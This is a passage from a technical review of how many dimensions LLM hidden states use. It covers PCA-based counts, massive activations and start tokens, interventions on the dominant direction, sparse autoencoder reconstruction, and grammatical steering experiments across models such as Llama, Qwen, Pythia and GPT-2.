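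PCA can also give a higher count in the middle layers than elsewhere. Kim (2026), in *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA*, examined 58 models from 14 families, ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. He applied PCA to the expanded vector inside the feed-forward step, just before $W_{\text{down}}$ reduces it to the model's normal width. In Gemma-3-4B, this vector has 10,240 coordinates.

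For each layer, Kim collected about 100,000 of these vectors, subtracted their mean $\bar h$ and calculated the principal components. He then rebuilt each vector from the first $d$ components:

$$\hat h^{(d)} = \bar h + P_d(h-\bar h)$$

Here $P_d$ projects a vector onto those components. The count is the smallest $d$ for which the average cosine similarity between $h$ and $\hat h^{(d)}$ is at least 0.99. Kim chose cosine similarity, which ignores the lengths of the vectors, because normalisation makes later steps respond mainly to direction.

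In 76 percent of the models, the middle third of the layers had a higher average count than the first and last thirds. The exceptions were mostly models with 1.7 billion parameters or fewer and members of the OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, whose profiles are flatter. An untrained version of Qwen2.5-3B needed about 91 percent of its components on average and had no rise in the middle, so the model acquires the profile during training. In Qwen3-8B, the profile was almost the same for English and Chinese text.

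The rise was strongest in the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. Qwen2.5-7B also has the most dominant single direction in Delisle and Tan's measurements of the residual stream. So the variance in a model's hidden states can be extremely concentrated even when its middle feed-forward steps use many directions.

Kim also compared his count with one based on explained variance. The two counts differed most in layer 2 of Qwen2.5-3B and layers 10 and 11 of Gemma-3-4B, where one direction held more than 90 percent of the variance. In the Qwen layer, a single component explained about 98 percent of the variance, but even with 10 percent of all the components, the average cosine similarity was only 0.73. By the cosine similarity criterion, the same vectors need more than a thousand dimensions.

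### Testing the feed-forward count

Kim tested whether his count reflects what the layers need by using it to make models smaller. He set the width of each layer's feed-forward step to the layer's count and removed the least active units. He then trained the smaller model to imitate the original's predictions on about 1.6 billion tokens. For comparison, he made two other versions with the same total width. One divided the width equally among the layers, and the other inverted the measured profile, so that layers with high counts became narrow.

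| Original model | Average score with measured widths | Lead over equal widths | Lead over inverted widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67.48 | +2.28 | +4.63 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.10 | +2.50 | +5.52 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 54.24 | +0.88 | +2.05 |
| Llama-3-8B | 61.83 | +0.52 | +0.99 |

The scores are averages over five multiple-choice benchmarks, and the leads are in percentage points. The measured widths gave the highest scores for all four models, and the benefit was larger for the two Qwen models, whose counts vary more from layer to layer. Kim found no meaningful effect for three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

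The inverted version shows that not every uneven distribution of width helps. Kim also gave Llama-3-8B the profile he had measured in Qwen3-8B, which rises more strongly in the middle. This version scored 60.53, slightly below the one with equal widths (60.85) and further below the one with Llama's own profile (61.72). These are single training runs, but they suggest that the benefit comes from matching the particular model, not from favouring the middle layers in general.

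Widths based on explained variance did as well as Kim's for Qwen2.5-3B but worse for Gemma-3-4B, where they scored 52.60, lower than equal widths did. In Gemma, the variance criterion cut layer 11 from 10,240 units to 128, while Kim's count left more than 8,000. This is evidence that directions with little variance can matter to a model's performance, at least inside the feed-forward step.

The test is less direct evidence about the original models. After pruning but before retraining, the equal-width version of Qwen3-8B scored higher than the version with measured widths (51.47 against 49.92), and the order reversed during retraining. So for that model, the measured widths seem to help the smaller network learn, which isn't quite the same as preserving dimensions that the original network used.

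### How these results can coexist with a count of one

The studies measured different vectors and counted dimensions in different ways:

| Study | Vectors | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Subramani | Hidden states of nouns, verbs and adjectives | PCA, 90% of variance | One dimension halfway through GPT-2, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| Cheng and colleagues | Hidden states of last tokens | Nearest neighbours | A middle peak on the order of ten |
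| Lee and colleagues | Hidden states of last tokens | PCA, 99% of variance; nearest neighbours | On the order of a thousand with PCA and ten with neighbours, averaged over layers |
| Kim | Activations inside the feed-forward step | PCA, cosine similarity of 0.99 | Highest in the middle third in 76% of models |

Where dimensions are measured matters because massive activations stay in the residual stream for many layers, while each feed-forward step starts from a normalised vector and computes new activations. Kim also measured the outputs of the feed-forward steps in six models, and in all six the dimension counts were higher in the middle layers. The updates can therefore be varied even when their sum looks one-dimensional, which agrees with Skean and colleagues' observation that entropy drops mainly when the model adds an output to the residual stream.

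The samples also differ in token position. The last token of a 20-word sequence is never the first token of the text, whereas Li and Subramani's sample probably included some first tokens in models without a start token. Sampling only last tokens therefore excludes most massive activations, though perhaps not those at punctuation marks and common words.

Any extreme tokens in a sample would have little effect on a nearest-neighbour estimate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 hidden states are displaced by 1,000 units. As in the earlier two-group example, this could reduce k90 to 1, but the other 9,900 hidden states keep the same neighbours at the same distances, so TwoNN or Gride would return almost the same number. Cheng and colleagues' peak therefore shows that ordinary hidden states vary in many ways locally, but not that their PCA count would be high.

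The choice of variance threshold could explain much of the difference between Lee and colleagues' PCA count and a k90 of 1. In Delisle and Tan's data, PC1 accounted for 95.7 percent of the variance at the middle layer of Pythia-6.9B, so k90 was 1. Reaching 99 percent would take another 3.3 of the remaining 4.3 percentage points. If the remaining variance were spread equally over the other 4,095 directions, k99 would be more than 3,100.

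Kim's criterion gives every vector the same weight, whatever its length. In the earlier example of one vector of length 1,000 and 100 vectors of length 10, all at right angles, k90 is 1. But one component reproduces only the long vector well, so the average cosine similarity is about 0.1. Raising the average to 0.99 takes nearly all the components.

Ignoring length can also hide variation. In the earlier example of a fixed vector of length 100 plus small, equal variance in each of ten directions, the mean alone has a cosine similarity of more than 0.999 with a typical vector. It would therefore meet Kim's criterion without any components, although k90 is 9. Vectors that share a large mean can have a low cosine count even if they vary in many directions, though a high count is still good evidence that vectors point in many directions.

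Every comparison between the studies involves several of these differences at once, so we can't tell from the published numbers how much each one contributes. To find out whether extreme tokens cause the collapse, researchers need to keep the model, layer and variance threshold the same and change only which tokens they count.

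## Whether the count survives a change of tokens or scale

Two studies report very different counts for the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Li and Subramani needed 2,051 principal components to reach 90 percent of the variance, about half of the 4,096 available. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan found about 97 percent of the variance along PC1 alone, so k90 is 1. Both teams applied PCA to hidden states, but they included different tokens, which is probably enough to explain the gap.

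### Leaving out the first token

Delisle and Tan repeated their PCA on up to 128 passages from Wikipedia, each cut off at 128 tokens. They did this with all the tokens, and then again without the first position and any special tokens. They also ran Llama and Gemma with the start token switched off. The table gives the PC1 share at the middle layer:

| Model | Start token | All tokens | Without first position and special tokens |
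|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Pythia-160M | None | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | None | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Added | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Switched off | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Added | 76.5% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Switched off | 8.8% | 8.7% |

In the normal version of Llama, the start token alone produces the dominant direction. Li and Subramani's sample has only nouns, verbs and adjectives, so it resembles the last column. If no direction accounts for more than 2.9 percent of the variance, at least 32 directions are needed to reach 90 percent, so the count could be 2,051 but not 1.

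GPT-2's PC1 share also drops to a few percent when the first position is excluded. GPT-2 has no start token, so the extreme vector belongs to whichever ordinary token comes first. Li and Subramani found a k90 of 1 for GPT-2, so their sample must include words in first position, unless their corpus gives very different results from Wikipedia.

The two Llama runs are nearly a controlled experiment because they use the same weights and passages. With the start token, the ordinary tokens have no dominant direction. Without it, PC1 holds 98.2 percent of their variance, and 91.3 percent even when the first token is excluded, so several ordinary tokens must have become extreme. Counting only ordinary tokens would therefore give a high-dimensional middle layer in the first run and a nearly one-dimensional one in the second.

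Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, has no dominant direction without its start token, even when the sample includes the first ordinary token. It seems to produce its extreme vectors mainly for the start token.

This control can easily go wrong, as it did with Gemma. When Delisle and Tan left out only the first position of each row of data, Gemma's PC1 share never fell below 66.7 percent, and with a limit of 512 tokens per passage it didn't fall at all. The likely reason is padding, the filler that brings shorter passages up to the same length. If the filler comes before the text, leaving out the first position removes only filler, and the start token stays in the sample.

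In the two Pythia models, the first token accounts for little of the top component's dominance. Excluding that token lowers the component's share of the variance from 92.4 to 88.2 percent in Pythia-160M and leaves it above 90 percent in Pythia-1.4B. The drop in Pythia-160M raises k90, the number of components needed to explain 90 percent of the variance, from 1 to at least 2, even though the distribution of activations has hardly changed.

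### The tokens behind Qwen's dominant direction

Leaving out the first position changes almost nothing in Qwen2.5-7B, where PC1 stays dominant. Delisle and Tan don't identify the tokens or coordinates responsible, but other measurements in their paper narrow the possibilities.

When tokens with very long vectors were separated from the rest in three models, they made up 1.40 percent of tokens in GPT-2, 1.88 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and 2.87 percent in Pythia-1.4B. First tokens make up about 1.3 percent of similar Wikipedia samples, so GPT-2 would have about one long vector per passage, Qwen about 1.5 and Pythia about two. This fits the table, where only GPT-2 loses its dominant direction when the first token is removed.

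Sun, Canziani and colleagues' tests of Qwen's vocabulary imply that nearly all of its first tokens have long vectors. If so, roughly half a percent of the tokens are at later positions and also have long vectors, which is enough to dominate the variance if they lie far enough away. These later tokens could plausibly be punctuation marks and line breaks, which have massive activations in several other models, but these figures don't confirm it.

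The alternative is a coordinate that varies widely over most words. Delisle and Tan's results for a newer model, Qwen3-8B-Base, count against that. They removed every token whose vector was more than five times as long as the median and calculated the PC1 share again:

| Layer of Qwen3-8B-Base | Tokens removed | PC1 share before | PC1 share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.80% | 99.7% | 2.9% |
| 18 | 0.82% | 99.1% | 2.5% |
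| 30 | 0.82% | 75.0% | 7.9% |

At layers 7 and 18, cutoffs of five, ten and twenty times the median all removed the same share of tokens, so almost no tokens lie between the extreme group and the ordinary ones. At layer 30, a cutoff of twenty times the median removed no tokens, so the extreme tokens had become less extreme relative to the others, as they do near the end of other models.

This is strong evidence that fewer than one token in a hundred produces the dominant direction in the middle of Qwen3-8B-Base, but weaker evidence about Qwen2.5-7B. The passages were at most 128 tokens long, and Delisle and Tan removed 0.8 percent of tokens, or about one in 128, so they may have removed mostly first tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B, later tokens matter too. A direct test would remove the long vectors from Qwen2.5-7B in the same way, recalculate the mean and repeat the PCA.

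### Whether tokenizers explain the two groups of models

Li and Subramani found a sharp collapse in GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, and gradual compression in BERT, DeBERTa, Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2. The start token probably explains the contrast between Qwen and Llama, and it could also explain most of this division. Of these models, only BERT, DeBERTa, Gemma and Llama have tokenizers that add a start token by default. Li and Subramani don't propose this explanation, which is inferred from their data and Delisle and Tan's.

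The first version of their paper contains indirect evidence about the tokenizer settings. It reports how many tokens each model uses per word:

| Model | Average tokens per word | Most tokens in one word | Words with more than one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.43 | 4 | 35.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.43 | 4 | 35.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.43 | 5 | 100% |

Llama's average and maximum tokens per word are both exactly one higher than Qwen's, and supposedly no word fits into a single Llama token. Li and Subramani attribute this to finer splitting, but a start token in front of every word would produce the same numbers. The reported share of words with more than one token is also 100 percent for BERT, DeBERTa and Gemma, but about 40 percent for GPT-2 and Pythia. Li and Subramani seem to have kept each tokenizer's default settings when they compiled these statistics. They probably did the same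 when they collected the hidden states, but that can't be confirmed from the token counts.

The paper also reports an average sentence length of 6.5 words, which would make first words unusually common. But 54,816 sampled words divided by 8,415 sentences is also 6.5, so the average probably counts only nouns, verbs and adjectives, in which case the full sentences are longer. The explanation doesn't depend on short sentences, though, because a small fraction of extreme words is enough to reduce k90 to 1.

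An extreme token can affect Li and Subramani's count only if it belongs to a noun, verb or adjective. Pythia and Qwen have extreme tokens after the first position, so their collapse might not depend on first words. If these later tokens are mostly punctuation, most of them aren't in the sample, and first words are the most likely cause of the collapse. If some are nouns, removing the first words will not be enough to raise the count.

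The main difficulty is OLMo-2. The token counts suggest that it has no start token, so its sample should contain first words too, but Li and Subramani needed 2,279 components for its middle layer. A missing start token therefore can't be enough to cause a collapse. The model must also give an extreme vector to the ordinary word that comes first, and some models, such as Gemma-2-2B, don't.

A possible reason is that OLMo-2 lacks vectors extreme enough to dominate the variance. It normalises the output of each attention and feed-forward step before adding it to the residual stream. Normalising these outputs greatly reduced the largest activation in a model that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained. Delisle and Tan didn't measure OLMo-2, so this part of the explanation still needs testing.

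The explanation would be easy to test on Li and Subramani's corpus. GPT-2's k90 should rise from 1 to dozens or hundreds if the first word of each sentence is left out, and Llama's should fall sharply if its start token is switched off. If GPT-2's k90 stayed at 1, the other words would have to be the cause.

### What rescaling does

Rescaling the hidden states before counting dimensions can completely change the count, even when the extreme tokens are included. This matters in models such as GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama, where each attention or feed-forward step takes a normalised copy of the hidden state as input. In OLMo-2, these steps take the raw hidden state instead.

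Normalisation treats each token separately, so a start token whose vector is a thousand times longer than the other tokens' vectors doesn't shrink the differences between those tokens. The next step can still use those differences in full.

Suppose 1 percent of the token vectors are extremely long and all point the same way, while the others point in many different directions. After every vector is rescaled to length 1, the ordinary ones average out near zero, and the extreme ones lie about 1 unit from that average. The extreme vectors then add 0.01 × 0.99 × 1², or about 0.01, to a total variance of about 1, so their share is about 1 percent however long they were before. Their share would be larger if the ordinary vectors all pointed in nearly the same direction, because the total variance would be much smaller.

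Delisle and Tan measured the PC1 share throughout Pythia-160M. It is 5 percent in the embeddings, above 90 percent for five consecutive middle layers and 64 percent after the last layer. In versions with random weights, it stays between about 4 and 5 percent everywhere. The trained model's final normalisation reduces the share from 64 to 6 percent, so most of the dominance is gone before the output step. But this drop comes at the end of the model, where k90 is already above 1 without any rescaling.

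There is some evidence from nearer the middle of GPT-2. Delisle and Tan examined sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild hidden states from a limited set of learned directions. If an autoencoder reproduces PC1 almost perfectly, its remaining error lies outside PC1, and the PC1 share $p_1$ follows from a ratio of two errors:

$$\frac{\text{error as a fraction of the variance outside PC1}}{\text{error as a fraction of all the variance}} \approx \frac{1}{1-p_1}$$

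For an OpenAI autoencoder trained on layer 8 of GPT-2, this ratio was 10.9 with the raw hidden states and 1.03 with normalised ones. These correspond to PC1 shares of about 91 and 3 percent. The second estimate is less certain, because reproducing PC1 accurately lowers the autoencoder's training loss by less when PC1 no longer dominates.

Rescaling can also matter when the sample contains no first tokens. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) gave Gemma 3 4B 85 short statements, some coherent and others contradictory or paradoxical, and asked it to classify them. Lee took one hidden state per prompt, at the last token before the answer. At layer 12 of 34, PC1 accounted for 92.2 percent of the variance, and the vectors' scores on PC1 had a correlation of 0.99995 with their lengths. After Lee rescaled every vector to length 1, PC1's share fell to 26.1 percent.

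So k90 was 1 before rescaling and must have been at least 4 afterwards. One direction still stood out, perhaps because the prompts were variations on only 17 cases. With 85 hidden states, the count could not have exceeded 84, so the experiment provides little evidence about how many dimensions the layer uses in general. But it shows that a dominant PC1 can reflect differences in vector length alone.

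In Delisle and Tan's data, PC1 also closely tracks vector length in Pythia-1.4B, with a correlation above 0.999 both for first tokens and for all later ones. Normalisation removes the length but keeps the direction, so the next step can still distinguish an extreme token by its direction.

### What lies outside PC1

Removing the few coordinates with massive activations is another possible control. It would eliminate most of the distance between the extreme tokens and the rest while leaving thousands of other coordinates unchanged. Neither Li and Subramani nor Delisle and Tan report a new count after doing this. But Delisle and Tan did measure how the variance outside PC1 is distributed, by calculating how much of it the next 64 principal components explain:

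| Model | Share of the remaining variance in the next 64 components |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 26% |

These figures give a minimum for the number of components needed to reach 90 percent of the remaining variance. Later components can't have more variance than earlier ones, so each component after the first 64 holds at most the average of those 64. In Pythia-6.9B, the first 64 hold 26 percent, or about 0.4 percent each, so reaching 90 percent takes at least another 160 components, for a total of more than 220. The same calculation gives a minimum of more than 140 for Qwen2.5-7B and more than 120 for GPT-2.

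All three have a k90 of 1 in the same data when PC1 is included. The extreme tokens were still in the sample, so some of the remaining variance may come from them. Even so, the collapsing models use far more than one direction in their middle layers, and Pythia-6.9B's remaining variance is spread over more directions than Llama's by this measure.

### What a dimension count should report

Researchers should report which token positions they counted and whether the model received a start token, since in Llama PC1's share of the variance can be 3 percent or 98 percent depending on that choice alone. Identifying the start token by its token ID is safer than relying on its position in a batch, because padding can shift that position.

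They should also give the length of the texts. For Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found a PC1 share of 88 percent when they cut text into full-length chunks of 128 tokens, 67 percent with chunks of 512, and 33 percent when they joined texts into sequences of 2,049. The same middle layer can therefore look almost one-dimensional or not, depending on the length of the input.

Researchers who remove extreme tokens need to recalculate the mean from the tokens that remain. Suppose 1 percent of the tokens are displaced by 1,000 units in one direction, and the others have a total variance of 100. The mean of all the tokens is then 10 units from the mean of the ordinary ones. If someone deletes the extreme tokens but keeps the old mean, every remaining token appears shifted by 10 units in the same direction. This adds 10² = 100 to the average squared distance from the old mean, so half of the apparent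 variance lies along a direction in which the ordinary tokens may not differ at all.

A report should also specify whether the PCA used raw or normalised hidden states, and whether the normalisation included the learned scale factors. Raw hidden states are the right choice for studying the residual stream itself, including the size of its largest values. To measure how varied the input to the next attention or feed-forward step is, it is better to use that input directly, which in most of these models is a normalised copy of the hidden state.

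Researchers should report the count with and without extreme tokens and state how they defined "extreme". A cutoff at a multiple of the median length works well if several multiples remove the same tokens, as they did in the middle of Qwen3-8B-Base. Reporting the PC1 share next to k90 would help readers recognise cases like Pythia-160M, where the count changes because the share falls from just above 90 percent to just below it.

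## Whether the model depends on the dominant direction

A model can depend on a direction that carries no information about the text. If a hidden state contained the same large number in every text, later layers could rely on it as they rely on a fixed weight. Removing the number would then make the model's predictions worse, even though nobody could use it to tell texts apart. Researchers therefore need experiments that change the dominant direction and measure how much worse the predictions become, and separate experiments that try to read properties of the text from it.

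### Removing PC1 or fixing it in place

Sun, Chen and colleagues found that setting the massive activations in LLaMA2 models to zero ruined the models' performance, but fixing these activations at their average over many texts did almost no harm. The models depend on the activations being large, but not on the small differences between texts, so the activations act much like a constant bias.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan made similar changes to PC1 at the middle layer of eight models. If $v$ is the unit vector along PC1 and $\bar h$ is the mean hidden state, their first intervention replaces each hidden state $h$ with

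$$h' = h - \big((h-\bar h)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

The intervention gives every token the average position along PC1 and changes nothing else. It nearly removes a massive activation, because most tokens are ordinary and the average lies near them. If 1 percent of tokens are 1,000 units away from the rest, it moves those tokens by 990 units and the others by only 10.

The second intervention replaces each token's PC1 value with the average for its position in the text. First tokens therefore keep their typical extreme value and lose only the variation between texts. The table gives the cross-entropy loss (lower is better), which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the correct next token.

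| Model | Unedited | PC1 at overall mean | PC1 at position mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.00 | 3.19 | 3.01 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.76 | 3.09 | 2.76 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.15 | 3.69 | 3.29 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 3.38 | 3.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

Removing a random direction raised the loss by at most 0.013 in any model, so all the models depend on PC1 far more than on a typical direction. In Qwen, setting the PC1 component to its overall mean made the typical probability of the correct token about 350 times lower.

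For GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, using the position mean repairs nearly all the damage, which supports the comparison with a constant bias. It works less well for Pythia and Qwen, where PC1 stays dominant even without the first token, probably because these models also have extreme tokens at later positions that vary from text to text. If one text in 200 has an extreme token at position 40, the average for that position is close to the ordinary value, so the second intervention removes the extreme value almost as thoroughly as the first.

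The remaining damage in Qwen could therefore mean that the model depends on the exact size of the extreme values, or only that it depends on certain tokens being marked as extreme. Giving each extreme token the average value of other extreme tokens would distinguish between these possibilities.

A direction's share of the variance also does not reliably indicate its importance. PC2 accounts for at most about 3 percent of the variance in GPT-2, but setting it to its mean raised the loss by 0.29. The same change in Gemma-2-9B lowered the loss by 0.09.

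### Where the damage occurs

Delisle and Tan also removed PC1 from the output of a single early feed-forward step, then restored its original value at the middle layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing PC1 in the second layer raised the loss from 2.60 to 10.91. Guessing uniformly among Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11.8, so the model had lost almost all its ability to predict text. Restoring PC1 fifteen layers later reduced the loss only to 10.82. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing PC1 in the fourth layer gave a loss of 10.11, and restoring it did not help.

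So these models depend on the large values in the layers between the one that produces them and the middle of the model. Attention sinks are the most likely reason. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted the feed-forward output that produces the massive activation in Llama-3-8B, the attention sink disappeared. Without a sink, other tokens would receive different mixtures of information, and restoring one number later would not undo the changes to their hidden states.

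The other models vary in how much they depend on PC1. In Pythia-6.9B, removing PC1 from the fifth layer's output raised the loss by 0.24, and restoring it later reversed about three quarters of that increase. In GPT-2, removing it from either of the two feed-forward steps that contributed most had no harmful effect, perhaps because each can partly replace the other.

### What PC1 reveals about the text

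To test whether PC1 carries information, Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on four tasks, two on the sentiment of reviews, one on the topic of news articles and one on emotions. The classifiers used hidden states averaged over up to 64 tokens. With the whole hidden state, average accuracy was between 79 and 86 percent, depending on the model. Removing PC1 changed it by less than 0.2 percentage points in all eight models. With PC1 alone, accuracy was 38 to 40 percent, compared with about 35 percent for random guessing.

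They also used hidden states to predict properties of single tokens. The results for Pythia-1.4B are typical. They are $R^2$ values, which equal 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average:

| Property | PC1 alone | Everything except PC1 | Whole hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the current token | 0.002 | 0.926 | 0.926 |
| Position in the text (logarithm) | 0.205 | 0.925 | 0.926 |
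| Uncertainty about the next token | 0.048 | 0.736 | 0.736 |
| Attention to the first token in the next layer | 0.011 | 0.850 | 0.850 |

PC1 predicts position best, presumably because it separates first tokens from the rest. It contributes more in Llama-3.1-8B, where it predicts how improbable the next token is under the model better than the rest of the hidden state does (0.319 against 0.192). This is probably also an effect of the start token, after which the model predicts a word without any context.

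PC1 does carry some information about token frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, the size of a token's PC1 value had a rank correlation of about 0.55 with the token's frequency, even with first tokens excluded. A linear prediction misses this relationship, probably because the few extreme tokens determine the fit. But the rest of the hidden state predicts frequency very well, so the model doesn't need PC1 to store this information.

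A direction could also matter by directly changing the scores of particular tokens. The output step scores each token by taking the dot product of the final vector and that token's row in the output matrix, so variation at right angles to the row doesn't change the score. In informal 2026 measurements of 18 models, the predicted token's row was about 84 to 87 degrees from the main directions in which hidden states vary between prompts. Most of that variation would therefore have little direct effect on the predicted token's score, although later layers could still use it.

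Angles near 90 degrees are normal in spaces with many dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is about 89.3 degrees from a given axis on average, so the measured angles are smaller than chance would produce. The measurements also compared prompts rather than all the tokens in a text, so they may not apply to a PC1 that comes from first tokens.

### Sparse autoencoders and the variance they miss

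A sparse autoencoder learns directions called features, and researchers hope each one represents something interpretable, such as plural nouns. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders had four times as many features as the hidden state has coordinates and could use at most 64 of them for each token.

Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by how much variance it explains. Let $E$ be its squared error as a fraction of the total variance, $E_1$ the error along PC1 as a fraction of the variance there, and $E_\perp$ the same fraction for all the other directions. The two parts of the error are at right angles, so their squares add up:

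$$E = p_1E_1 + (1-p_1)E_\perp$$

As before, $p_1$ is the PC1 share. The autoencoders reproduce PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is negligible. This leads to the ratio used earlier to estimate GPT-2's PC1 share:

$$\frac{E_\perp}{E} \approx \frac{1}{1-p_1}$$

For Qwen2.5-7B, PC1 accounted for 99.888 percent of the variance on test text, so the total variance was about 890 times the variance outside PC1. The autoencoder explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside PC1. Reproducing only the mean and PC1 would explain 99.89 percent of the total.

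| Model | Total variance explained | Variance missed outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.96% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 99.56% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.17% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 98.72% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.33% | 21.7% |

Qwen's autoencoder had the best usual score of the nine models compared on both measures, but the worst score outside PC1.

PC1 also distorts measurements of which features matter. The usual test removes a feature from the reconstruction and measures how much the model's loss rises. But an autoencoder can build PC1 from several features that point partly in other directions, as long as their components in those directions cancel out.

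Suppose $v$ is PC1, $u$ is a direction at right angles to it, and two features are $0.5v + 0.87u$ and $0.5v - 0.87u$. Adding 1,000 units of each gives 1,000 units along $v$ and none along $u$. Removing one feature leaves 500 units along $v$ and introduces about 870 along $u$. The loss may then rise sharply, even if the original model never used $u$.

Delisle and Tan found evidence of this effect in GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. For the 50 features that seemed most important, they removed only the part outside PC1 and left the reconstruction of PC1 intact. This raised the loss 88 to 100 percent as much as removing the whole feature. But when they removed 141 features related to PC1 from Qwen's autoencoder at once, losing PC1 itself accounted for 6.1 of the 7.7 units of added loss. Removing single features can therefore mislead researchers about why the loss rises, but the model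 does depend on PC1.

Since $u$ could be almost any direction, autoencoders trained from different random starting points build PC1 in different ways. In each of the five most affected models, an average of at least 43 of the 50 most important features had no close match in another run.

To avoid the problem, the researchers removed PC1 from the hidden states before training and added its original value back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. Reconstruction also improved. In Qwen, the error outside PC1 fell from 33.0 to 21.8 percent, and replacing the hidden states with reconstructions raised the model's loss by 0.065 instead of 0.115. In the other models, reconstruction improved by only 0.8 to 4.9 percent.

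The new autoencoders stored the PC1 value in addition to 64 features, which gave them a small advantage. But Qwen's autoencoder kept 99 percent of the improvement with only 63 features. Whenever a token had an extremely long vector, the original autoencoder had used about 63 of its 64 features on PC1, which left almost none for anything else about that token.

### Steering inflection

Li and Subramani's steering results don't show that a collapse makes grammar harder to control. The only model they name in which steering suddenly became less effective is DeBERTa-v3-Large, which did not collapse. At its middle layer, it takes 635 of the 1,024 components to reach 90 percent of the variance.

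The success rates of 98 to 100 percent in most models are also less informative than they seem, because a probe judged the success. A linear probe's score for "plural" is $w\cdot h$, where $w$ is a vector of learned weights. Adding the difference between the average plural and singular hidden states raises that score by

$$w\cdot(\mu_{\text{plural}}-\mu_{\text{singular}})$$

This is the difference between the average "plural" scores of plural and singular words, which must be large if the probe is accurate. A probe that detects inflection will therefore nearly always respond to this kind of steering, whether or not the model uses the same direction.

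The appendix's formula for the steering vectors adds another complication:

$$s_i = \mu_i - \lambda\,\bar\mu_{\text{others}}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average hidden state for the target inflection, $\bar\mu_{\text{others}}$ is the average for the other inflections, and $\lambda$ is the strength, which ranged from 1 to 100. Because $\lambda$ multiplies only the second term, any large vector $m$ that all the averages share cancels at $\lambda=1$, but $\lambda=5$ adds $-4m$ to every word. That could change the probe's prediction without making a word more plural, especially in layers with a large average vector. The results at $\lambda=1$ are therefore the easiest to interpret.

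Delisle and Tan tested whether changing five autoencoder features would switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". They used phrases such as "The key near the cabinets", where the verb must agree with the subject despite a distracting noun. They copied in the features' values from a version with the subject's other form, singular or plural. They counted the edit as a success only if copying the same features from a version with a different distracting noun left the preference unchanged.

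They first chose the five features from the 50 that did the most damage when removed, then from the 50 most damaging after excluding features aligned with PC1. This table gives the success rates:

| Model | From all features | Without PC1-aligned features | Without PC1-aligned features, double strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9% | 49% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 32% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 4% | 47% |
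| Gemma-2-2B | 65% | 65% | 79% |

In the first three models, k90 is 1 at the layer where the researchers made these edits. The features that seemed most important there had no effect on agreement, but features with hardly any component along PC1 did affect it. This is direct evidence that the models use directions other than the dominant one for grammar.

The results don't establish that a collapse weakens steering. Gemma-2-2B has the lowest PC1 share of the four models and was the easiest to steer, which is consistent with such an effect. But in a second experiment, which applied the edits to the autoencoder's reconstructions, the success rate was 67 percent for Pythia-1.4B and zero for Pythia-6.9B, although their PC1 shares are almost equal. Success also depends on whether the autoencoder has learned suitable features.

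### Models without extreme tokens

Models designed to avoid massive activations can show whether a network needs them. The clearest comparison of dimension comes from DINOv2, a vision model that divides an image into patches and processes each as a token. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 accounted for 96.2 percent of the variance among its patches at layer 8, but only 4.0 percent in a version trained with four registers, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. The longest patch vector was 57 times the median length in the standard model and 1.7 times with registers.

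They also added a register to the standard model without retraining it. Redirecting the output of 50 neurons from the patches to this register lowered the PC1 share to 4.0 percent, but redirecting only two left it at 75.7 percent.

The PCA excluded the registers, so the extreme values may have moved there. Similarly, when Llama's start token is present, the remaining tokens have no dominant direction. Neither case shows that a model can work without extreme values, but ordinary tokens don't need to have them if another token can.

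Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested changes to normalisation that made massive activations much smaller without making predictions worse. So a model trained with massive activations may fail without them, even though another model can apparently learn to predict text equally well with far smaller ones. The researchers didn't count the dimensions those models use, so the models may still have a dominant direction.

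Some newer designs reduce the need for a first-token sink. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models give each attention head a learned value that can absorb surplus attention, and gated attention lets a head reduce its own output. Measuring k90 in these models over all tokens, including the first, would test whether the collapse depends on the sink. If it does, k90 should be high in their middle layers.
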